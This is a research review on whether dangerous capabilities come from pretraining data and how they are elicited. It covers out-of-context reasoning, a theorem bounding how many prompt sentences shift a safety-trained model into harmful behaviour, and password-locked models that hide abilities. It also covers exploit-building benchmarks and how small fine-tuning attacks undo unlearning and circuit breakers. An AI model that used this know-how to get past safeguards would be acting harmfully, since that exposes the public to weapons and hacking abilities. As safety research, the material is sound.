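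The researchers measured translation with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the output matches human translations. Given a few example pairs in the prompt, GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, where it could draw on its much stronger English. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 in that direction. A few fragments were therefore more useful where the model could combine them with a skill learned from abundant text. The same could happen with a few fragments about weapons in a model that is already good at biology.

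In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested a harder case than the French fragments, because no training example stated the fact to be learned. They gave five famous cities labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance only narrows the location to a circle, but several together fix it at a point. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, with none of the statements in the prompt, the models named the right one 56 per cent of the time.

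Other versions of the experiment replaced geography with statistics or mathematics. Some models saw only the results of individual coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90 per cent confidence. Yet in 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen from the probabilities it gave. Models that saw single inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write its definition. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning worked worse on every task the researchers compared, so the fine-tuned models probably made the inference during training rather than when asked.

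Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires real reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the model's context. This matters for filtering training data because a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact but leave enough hints for the model to infer it. Treutlein and colleagues give standard laboratory protocols as a possible source of such hints. However, they fine-tuned on thousands of uniform clues about a few hidden facts, whereas the clues in a pretraining corpus are scattered among unrelated documents. They also found the effect unreliable and thought 2024 models were unlikely to show it in safety-relevant settings, which would require much more complex inferences.

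Later experiments locate the weakness more exactly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but when they had to give the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance. They could answer if the two facts had appeared in the same document, or if one was a real fact from pretraining. The last result fits the earlier city experiment, where models could often pick out a typical food of City 50337. They had inferred the city during fine-tuning, but had already learned about its food in pretraining.

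So a hidden fact is easier to use if it connects to something the model knows well. But the same models usually succeeded with the invented facts when they could write out their reasoning, as current models routinely do, so this offers only limited reassurance. The difficulty may also be shrinking. Evans calls recent posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt on reasoning of this kind a notable update on past work. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o could use descriptions of fictional chatbots to infer which one had produced a given text, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

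The inferences models draw from their training data are not always reliable. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that models trained on statements such as a < b and b < c mostly judged a < c better than chance, but not consistently. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied five models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and found that the process behind correct inferences also produces false ones, because a model can associate two concepts that have no causal connection. A model that fills a gap in a dangerous procedure this way may fill it wrongly, and a user without expertise would have trouble noticing.

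### A base model as a mixture of behaviours

Web text also contains people lying, threatening and helping each other commit crimes, and a model that predicts it well must be able to continue in the same manner. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this into a mathematical argument about why post-training might leave such behaviour within reach. They write the probability that a model gives to a text s as a mixture:

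P(s) = α·P₋(s) + (1 − α)·P₊(s)

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, which we can think of as the distribution of text from the worst sources, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The weight α is P₋'s share before anyone types a prompt.

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, in favour of whichever component makes the prompt more probable. Suppose each sentence of context favours P₋ by β nats, meaning that it is e^β times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. After n sentences the odds of the ill-behaved component are:

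α/(1 − α) · e^(βn)

If α is one in a million and β is 1, the ill-behaved component has a weight of about 2 per cent after 10 sentences, 50 per cent after about 14 (ln 999,999 ≈ 13.8) and 99.8 per cent after 20. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer at the start adds only ln 1,000 ≈ 7 sentences, because the component's odds grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

The formal theorem scores behaviour from −1 to +1 and assumes that P₋ averages at most some negative score γ after any prompt. Some prompt then brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ or below, and its length in sentences is at most:

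(1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

With the same α and β, and with ε = 0.1, this comes to about 18 sentences. If the developer generates 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound rises by ln 100 ≈ 5 sentences. A fixed opening instruction to behave well raises the bound roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model that had already received safety training. They fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes, used it to generate prompts, and gave those prompts to the original. The fitted values implied that the original's behaviour would change after about three sentences, roughly what they observed. Their β was around 5 to 20 nats a sentence, far higher than in the example above.

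### How well the mixture argument holds up

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the substantial assumption is that one part stays bad after every prompt and remains easy to distinguish from the other. But a court report may quote pages of threats and then condemn them, so a long threatening passage need not favour P₋ by much. No one can extract the true components from a trained model, so the fine-tuned copy is a stand-in, and fine-tuning may have given it behaviour that the original never had. The prompts still changed the original model's behaviour, but that doesn't establish that a mixture is the reason.

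A fixed β is also too simple. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers in the style of a psychopathic, narcissistic or other unusual persona. The log-odds of the persona grew with the number of examples N as N^(1−k), with k above zero, so each further example counted for less. If the log-odds grew as the square root of N, the million-to-one case would need 13.8² ≈ 191 examples instead of 14, so the behaviour would take a longer prompt but could still be reached. The model still switched to the persona fairly suddenly, and the fitted formula closely predicted the number of examples at which it did so (a correlation of 0.97).

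There is good evidence that post-training can lower α without reducing it to zero. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In their fitted model, instruction tuning made harmful behaviour less probable at the start, but enough examples in the prompt still brought it back. They also trained small models on artificial sequences from five known sources, then fine-tuned them on one. Light fine-tuning mostly changed the starting weight on each source, while heavier fine-tuning also damaged the models' knowledge of the other four, so suppression doesn't have to be superficial. Formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about equally well, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models use Bayesian reasoning.

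Post-training may help an attacker in one respect. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained Llama 2 than in its base model. If safety training cut α from one in a million to one in a trillion but raised β from 1 to 5, an attacker would need about 6 sentences instead of 14 to reach even odds. They leave this as a conjecture, and it rests on the same stand-in for the harmful component.

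The argument is much more about dispositions than knowledge. A prompt can shift weight towards a component that imitates a weapons expert, but the imitation will be no more accurate than what the model has learned. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee that a model would keep up the behaviour throughout a long answer.

### From predicting an act to carrying it out

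During pretraining, each prediction starts from text that someone else wrote. If a model mispredicts one line of a report on a computer break-in, the next prediction still starts from the correct line. A model that attempts the break-in has to continue from any mistake it makes. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't correct errors, it completes 50 steps only about 8 per cent of the time, even though it would look like an expert on any single step.

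A model can carry out an attack much better if it notices errors and recovers from them, but published accounts often leave out the failed attempts that would teach this. They also leave out much of what the writer saw and did between one sentence and the next. A low prediction loss on accounts of an attack is therefore weak evidence that a model could carry one out.

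## Whether later training unlocks old abilities or builds new ones

A model that is good at predicting accounts of a break-in may need only a better prompt to carry one out, or it may need months of further training. Premise 3 depends on which is closer to the truth, because it holds that bringing out dangerous abilities the model already has takes far less training than building them would. Testing the premise means measuring how much training each takes.

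### Latency as a matter of cost

How latent an ability is depends on how much less prompting, sampling or training a model needs to show it than a matched model pretrained without the relevant material. When a base model passes a chemistry test after fine-tuning on 20 examples, the ability was latent if the matched model needs 20,000, but hardly latent if it needs only 30.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) focuses on what a model can produce within a finite budget, because a language model gives some probability to nearly every sequence of tokens and so could in principle produce nearly anything. Some behaviours appear under ordinary sampling, some are rare but turn up if the model tries often enough, and others lie behind a barrier, a series of steps that are each improbable. On this account, post-training elicits a capability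 if it makes behaviour already within the budget more frequent, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within the budget. Because the distinction depends on the budget, a well-funded attacker may be able to elicit a capability that a poorer one would have to create.

Test scores can't locate this line, because a model with a latent ability and a model with no ability at all may both score zero. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that can separate them. The model goes through n training examples in order. Before it trains on each one, the researcher records its loss on the answer in bits. The researcher then subtracts what the finished model would lose on n new examples:

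EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n·L_test

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's loss on example i after training on the examples before it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The result is the amount of generally useful information the model took from the training data.

Two models could both start at 5 bits per answer and reach 0.5 by the end of 100 examples. If one drops to 0.5 after a single example, its excess is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 bits. If the other improves steadily and averages 2.75 bits, its excess is 100 × (2.75 − 0.5) = 225 bits. The second model had to learn fifty times as much, even though both have the same scores before and after training.

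One example can be enough when the model already has the ability and the example only has to show what the user wants. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single demonstration can show which kind of answer is intended. Teaching missing facts can take many more examples. If a task needs 20 unrelated facts and each example supplies one at random, it takes about 72 examples on average to cover them all, and whoever writes the examples has to know the facts.

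Experiments support the idea that very small interventions can unlock existing abilities. *Bits That Count* uses the same measure and reports that when an ability is latent, a few bits in one example can often unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. This result limits how much of the model had to change, but it gives little indication of how many examples the training used.

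Researchers can compute excess description length from an ordinary training log, which takes far less compute than the counterfactual test of seeding because they don't have to repeat pretraining. It measures how near the model was to having the ability, but doesn't identify which earlier data brought it there.

### Many attempts at one problem

Sampling is the simplest form of elicitation, and researchers measure it with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then:

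pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.2 per cent looks incapable, because it will usually fail 10 times in a row. Its chance of at least one success is only 18 per cent over 100 attempts (pass@100), but rises to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent, over 1,000.

This calculation applies to a single problem. An average success rate of 0.2 per cent over a whole benchmark could also mean that the model always solves one problem in 500 and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts would not raise the score. Researchers therefore calculate pass@k for each problem before averaging.

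The danger of a high pass@k also depends on how easy it is to check the answers. A hacker can run 1,000 candidate exploits against a copy of the target and keep the one that works, but someone with 1,000 candidate laboratory protocols would have to try them in a laboratory or already know enough to pick the right one.

Guessing can inflate the figure too. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 attempts. To check for this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that their base model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from a set of school problems and for five of six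 from the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. Most of the successes were therefore not lucky guesses, but the samples are small.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model can do, so it is hard to tell whether elicitation has found all its abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, addressed this by hiding a known ability. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to restore the good answers without the password. The models' scores with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

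On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge required a few hundred demonstrations. This fits the information measure, since the answer to a four-choice question carries at most 2 bits and a worked solution carries many more.

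When the researchers had locked both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from one also largely restored ability in the other, in some cases even when each had its own password. An attacker might therefore be able to restore a suppressed dangerous ability with harmless examples. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked didn't help much.

In one of the two situations where recovery failed, the demonstrations came from a weaker model that was often wrong, and performance stayed below the hidden level however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3, which tested for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning the model on an earlier Claude's output. The problem would be worse for abilities that no available demonstrator has.

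The other failure came when the researchers had no demonstrations and used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. In one version, the model produced 640 answers a round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the programming ability but did badly on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

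Real latent abilities may be harder to recover than these, because the researchers trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, while a real latent ability would probably be picked up from scattered web pages. They also ran a toy experiment on models of 18 million parameters that applied made-up functions to strings of digits. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning, though the amounts were still small. This gives some support to premise 4, at least for models this small and tasks this simple.

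### What reinforcement learning adds

The dispute is over whether reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check builds new abilities or unlocks old ones. If it builds new ones, an audit of the base model would miss them.

There is a theoretical reason to expect that it only makes existing ones more reliable. Developers often penalise a model for drifting away from its starting point during reinforcement learning. Li and Liu set out the best result that such training can reach:

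q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/λ)

Here p₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, q(y|x) is the trained model's, R is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the starting model is right 0.2 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the trained model is right 98 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds by only 2.7, so the trained model is right 0.5 per cent of the time.

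So reweighting alone could explain a jump from near-total failure to near-total success. But the formula can't raise a probability from zero, and in practice the starting probability must be high enough for the right answer to be sampled, because an algorithm can only reward answers it has sampled. If the right answer has a probability of one in a billion, a run that samples a few hundred thousand answers will almost certainly never produce it.

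Yue and colleagues looked for reweighting in practice by comparing base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

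This can happen because training concentrates a model's answers. If a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, its pass@1 is 10 per cent and its pass@100 is almost 100 per cent. If training then raises the success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent while pass@100 falls to 50 per cent. In one of Yue and colleagues' own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell steadily. The pattern appeared in runs that had no penalty for drifting, so the formula above doesn't fully explain it.

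They also found, on only two problems, that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. Their broader conclusion, that the base model bounds what reinforcement learning can achieve, is also stronger than the evidence, because mathematics and programming are among the subjects that pretraining covers most thoroughly. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

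Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did extend what it could solve. The fine-tuned model beat its base model however many attempts each was given. The added ability came from DeepSeek-R1, so an attacker with access to a strong model may depend less on what a weaker one learned in pretraining.

### Experiments that control both stages

To find out when reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model's abilities, researchers need to know what the base model learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models of 100 million parameters entirely on artificial arithmetic problems, written as stories about zoos or schools. Each problem required a known number of operations. A program checked every step, so a correct final answer did not count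 if the steps were wrong.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the base model occasionally succeeded. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised pass@128 by as much as 42 per cent, and the improvement carried over to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the limit of what the model can do.

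A second experiment comes very close to the counterfactual test of seeding. In pretraining, the models learned long problems in one kind of story but saw only problems with at most two operations in another. They then all received the same reinforcement learning on both kinds. When the second kind made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. At 1 per cent, they transferred it even to problems with 20 operations. Whether later training could build something much more complex therefore depended on a little simple material in pretraining. However, 1 per cent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is 100 million, far more than a few stray documents would contain.

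In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model that was closer to an ordinary language model. They pretrained it on 50 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to the copies. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the share of school mathematics problems solved at the first attempt from about 2 to about 18 per cent. Such early copies were unreliable, and some runs did not improve at all. In general, the more problems a copy could solve in several attempts before reinforcement learning, the better it did afterwards.

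They then pretrained two more models, one with four times as many parameters and one with 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. On competition problems, the larger model started with a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the original did. The model with the extra data gained substantially more. This is good evidence that the content of pretraining affects how much later training can achieve, although the extra data also made pretraining longer.

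Bansal and colleagues dispute the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has. When they applied it directly to a pretrained copy, it raised both the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and the share solved within 32 attempts (pass@32). Pass@32 fell slightly only when they had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, so they attribute the drop to the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' earlier result, because in mathematics they also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The number of attempts may explain some of the difference, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more than 32 to overtake the trained ones, and Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32.

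### Knowing the parts without the whole

A base model may know every step of a task and still be unable to put the steps together. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) isolates this problem with two operations on a five-digit string. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145. The test problems combined F and G in sequences of two to four operations.

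Qu fine-tuned three small language models in different ways, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of test problems the models solved on the first attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
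| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Models that had learned F and G separately did each almost perfectly, but two of the three learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A hundred examples combining F and G were enough for them to start learning. The same examples didn't help models that had not learned G separately. Knowing F and G therefore made the combination easier to learn, as stated in premise 3, but didn't give the models the combined ability.

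Qu found that Gemma, which looks like an exception, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before training began. It had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet it improved greatly. If it solved each of the six training problems only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. The test used 9,600 attempts, so a score of zero was quite likely even at that rate. A safety evaluation that samples a few thousand answers could miss a dangerous ability in the same way.

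Models that learned G only inside combined examples sometimes used it correctly within a full solution after 300 such examples, but they almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. Testing a model on the separate components of a dangerous task could therefore also understate what it can do with them together.

The tasks are tiny, and Qu taught the operations by fine-tuning models that were already pretrained, so the experiment only imitates the relation between pretraining and later training. Qu also acknowledges that the results don't establish that testing the parts predicts anything that pass@k doesn't.

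### What this means for premise 3

The results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Reinforcement learning makes an ability more reliable when the base model already succeeds fairly often, and builds new combinations of abilities when it rarely succeeds. If the model never succeeds in the attempts the budget allows, the training has no effect until someone supplies examples.

Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and a pretrained model picks the right action 30 per cent of the time at each one. It completes the attack about once in 170,000 attempts. If later training raises the rate to 90 per cent per step, the model succeeds 35 per cent of the time. The model could already take each action after pretraining, but later training made it reliable enough to combine them, so for practical purposes the ability to carry out the attack is new.

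So premise 3 can be true even if the base model has no fully formed dangerous abilities. The premise is strongest for abilities that need only a change of format or willingness, where a handful of examples may be enough. It is weaker for long tasks, because an attacker must also give the model a way to practise them. Hacking is well suited to such practice, since a program can check whether a break-in worked. No program can easily check whether a biological procedure would work, so reinforcement learning is less likely to teach a model to combine what it knows about biology.

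*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA prepares its Nemotron models to work as software agents. The models' pretraining data contains almost no records of agents at work, so the researchers added a mid-training stage of up to 500 billion tokens. This data was mostly real software projects and their histories, and about 10 per cent was recorded sessions of AI agents. The researchers then fine-tuned models with and without this stage on the same 100 billion tokens.

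With the mid-training, one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 60.7 to 64.5 per cent on the first attempt and from 72.2 to 75.0 per cent within three attempts. The gain within three attempts suggests that the model could solve new problems and was more reliable on familiar ones. In a shorter run, training on software projects alone added less than a point, and the recorded sessions accounted for most of the gain. This fits the earlier point that accounts of finished work leave out much of what someone needs in order to do the work.

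The model without mid-training still reached 60.7 per cent, so the extra stage was far from essential. But 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning is much more than light elicitation. For this kind of skill, a short fine-tuning run on the base model could badly underestimate what the developer will eventually get it to do.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Claude Mythos Preview is the most prominent example of a model with dangerous abilities that its developer says it did not aim for. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They add that the improvements behind these capabilities also made the model better at repairing flaws.

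Others have repeated the claim in a stronger form. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks". The original claim is narrower, because a developer could train a model to find and repair security flaws, which is a security-related task, without explicitly training it to exploit them. The word "explicitly" also allows for security material in the pretraining data, and it would be hard to assemble a large collection of public code and web pages without any.

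Carlini and colleagues' statement is good evidence of what Anthropic intended to train, because they were in a position to know. It supports premise 1 in a broad sense, since the model gained a dangerous skill along with useful ones. But it doesn't show that the skill came from pretraining, because they attribute it to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which developers pursue with mid-training and reinforcement learning.

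In the tests, Mythos Preview found flaws that nobody had reported, so it can't have memorised them from its training data. But this doesn't show which stage of training produced the skill, because the ability to handle new cases could come from prediction in pretraining, from practice in later training, or from both.

Later results give some idea of what was new in Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one. The ExploitBench benchmark uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. All the models tested could trigger the flaws, but with the benchmark's standard tools, only Mythos Preview went on to take full control of the engine,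 which it did for 21 of the flaws. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks across several kinds of software, it succeeded 157 times by the intended route, against 15 for Opus 4.6.

This partly resembles Qu's experiment on a larger scale, in that the component skills were widespread and their combination was new. But Opus 4.6 also lacked one of the skills, since it could rarely get out of the protected area where the engine runs web programs, while Mythos Preview did so in over half of the cases. These are also two different models, whereas Qu compared each model with itself before and after training.

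The Firefox results show that a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If Opus 4.6 produced its two working exploits in 400 attempts, and each attempt was equally likely to succeed, another 500 attempts would have had a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one more. The ability was rare in Opus 4.6 but not absent, unless both successes came from one unusually easy flaw.

Assuming Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 started from different base models, Anthropic could trace the hacking skill to a training stage by giving each base model the other's post-training. Pretraining or mid-training supplied most of the skill if it appears with the Mythos Preview base model, while reinforcement learning or fine-tuning did if it appears with the Mythos Preview post-training. The skill might also appear only when both come from Mythos Preview, as the small experiments suggest. A cheaper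 option would be to sample the Mythos Preview base model thousands of times on the Firefox flaws. But base models are poor at working as agents, so a score of zero could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that it couldn't operate the tools.

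## How well dangerous knowledge can be removed after pretraining

A developer whose base model contains dangerous biology knowledge can pretrain a new model without it or try to remove it from the existing one. Removal is usually far cheaper, so premise 4, that prevention beats suppression, depends on how well removal works.

### Refusing, suppressing and removing

A model that *refuses* has learned to decline certain requests but has the knowledge to answer them. If the knowledge is *suppressed*, the model gives wrong or meaningless answers, though its weights still contain the right ones. Knowledge is *removed* only when the weights no longer contain it. All three kinds of model can score close to chance on the same test.

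Deeb and Roger (2024) give an exact definition of removal in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Take a question whose answer Y nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the trained weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, the answer is gone if and only if:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

If the organisation had begun a year later, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way. A model that is certain of the answer holds 1 bit of information about it, and teaching the model to refuse does not remove that bit.

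Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so researchers test how hard it is to bring the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal may be a stricter standard than safety requires, because it might be sufficient to make the knowledge hard enough to reach.

### How RMU and circuit breaking work

The best-known unlearning method for hazardous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP. It works on *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. It uses a *forget set* of text on the dangerous subject, such as the papers behind WMDP-Bio, and a *retain set* of other text, such as Wikipedia articles. Training then goes as follows:

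1. The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and draws a random direction u, which stays the same throughout.
2. It runs forget text through the model and measures how far the activations at one chosen layer are from c·u, where the number c sets the length of the target.
3. It runs retain text through the model and the frozen copy, and measures how far apart their activations are at that layer.
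4. It adjusts the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both distances.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as the sum of two terms:

L = E‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α·E‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's activation on text x, h₀(x) is the frozen copy's activation, x_F and x_R are forget and retain texts, and α weights the retain term. The first term pushes activations on dangerous text towards the random vector, and the second holds activations on other text where they were.

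The later layers then receive nearly the same vector whichever dangerous question the user asks. That vector carries little information about which question it was, so the model becomes less confident and gives wrong or nonsensical answers. But the loss has no term for the stored facts.

Early tests were encouraging. Li and colleagues tried a version that replaced the random direction with the difference between the activations for "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" in a dangerous subject. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations barely beat chance at recovering the answers. An automated search took under 50 steps to find a prompt that extracted them from the original 34-billion-parameter model, but failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. The main drawback was that the method also erased harmless knowledge of introductory virology.

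*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes *circuit breaking*, which also redirects activations. Training pushes the model's internal representations of harmful content to be at right angles to the original ones, so the model can't coherently continue a harmful answer, even one it has already begun. The method doesn't push them toward a fixed random target, but it too leaves the stored knowledge in place.

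### A test that separates hiding from removal

An attacker who fine-tunes an unlearned model on dangerous papers may be teaching it the answers. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by dividing the facts to be unlearned into two sets, T and V, chosen so that knowing one set doesn't help anyone guess the other. The developer unlearns both. The attacker then retrains the model on T alone, and the researchers test it on V. If the model recovers the facts in V, its weights must still have contained them.

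The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three collections of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. Each time, the attacker retrained the model on 628 facts and the researchers tested it on 157 others. They calculated the *recovery rate* by dividing the unlearned model's score on those 157 by the original model's score after the same retraining. It was at least 88 per cent for RMU and two other methods, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 per cent.

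Random guessing on four-choice questions produces a substantial recovery rate. If the original model scores 65 per cent, a model that guesses at random would still score 25 per cent, which is a recovery rate of 38 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would correspond to a score of 57 per cent, so most of the knowledge had survived even after allowing for guessing.

Two of the three unlearning methods worked better on facts that the model had learned recently. The researchers fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birth years for invented people, then used each method to make it unlearn them. RMU still hid the facts without removing them, but the other two methods kept the recovery rate below 35 per cent, not far above chance. Testing unlearning on invented facts that a model has just been taught may therefore exaggerate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

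Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had deliberately hidden in a model. They taught the model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, which left the facts in the first half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on these facts from 98 to 35 per cent, and the test brought it back to 83 per cent.

A failed recovery is weaker evidence because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not reveal V even though V was still there. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into parts that don't help with each other. The best evidence on removal therefore concerns precise knowledge.

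### How little fine-tuning restores the knowledge

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary refusal training with two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. NPO lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten. The original model scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP-Bio, and all three methods reduced its score to below 30 per cent.

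The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 10 examples from the retain set, which covered biology outside the dangerous topics. Accuracy rose to 61.6 per cent for the RMU model, 57.0 for the refusal-trained model and 52.7 for the NPO model. The RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, far more than it could have learned from 10 short texts on other topics. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

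*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* reports a broader set of attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight removal methods to Llama 3 8B, then attacked the resulting models with prompts and by tampering with weights or activations. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for four of the methods and a conversation score showing how usable each model remained.

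| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM, which erases concepts | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
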